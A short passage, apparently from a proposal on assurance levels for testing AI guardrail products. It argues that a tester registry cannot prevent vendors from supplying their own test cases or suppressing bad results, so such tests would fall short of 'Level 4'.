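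A registry could help guardrail buyers find competent testers, but a registered tester can still agree to use the vendor's cases or let the vendor suppress a bad result. A test with either of these conditions would not reach Level 4 on the scale proposed here, whatever the tester's qualifications.
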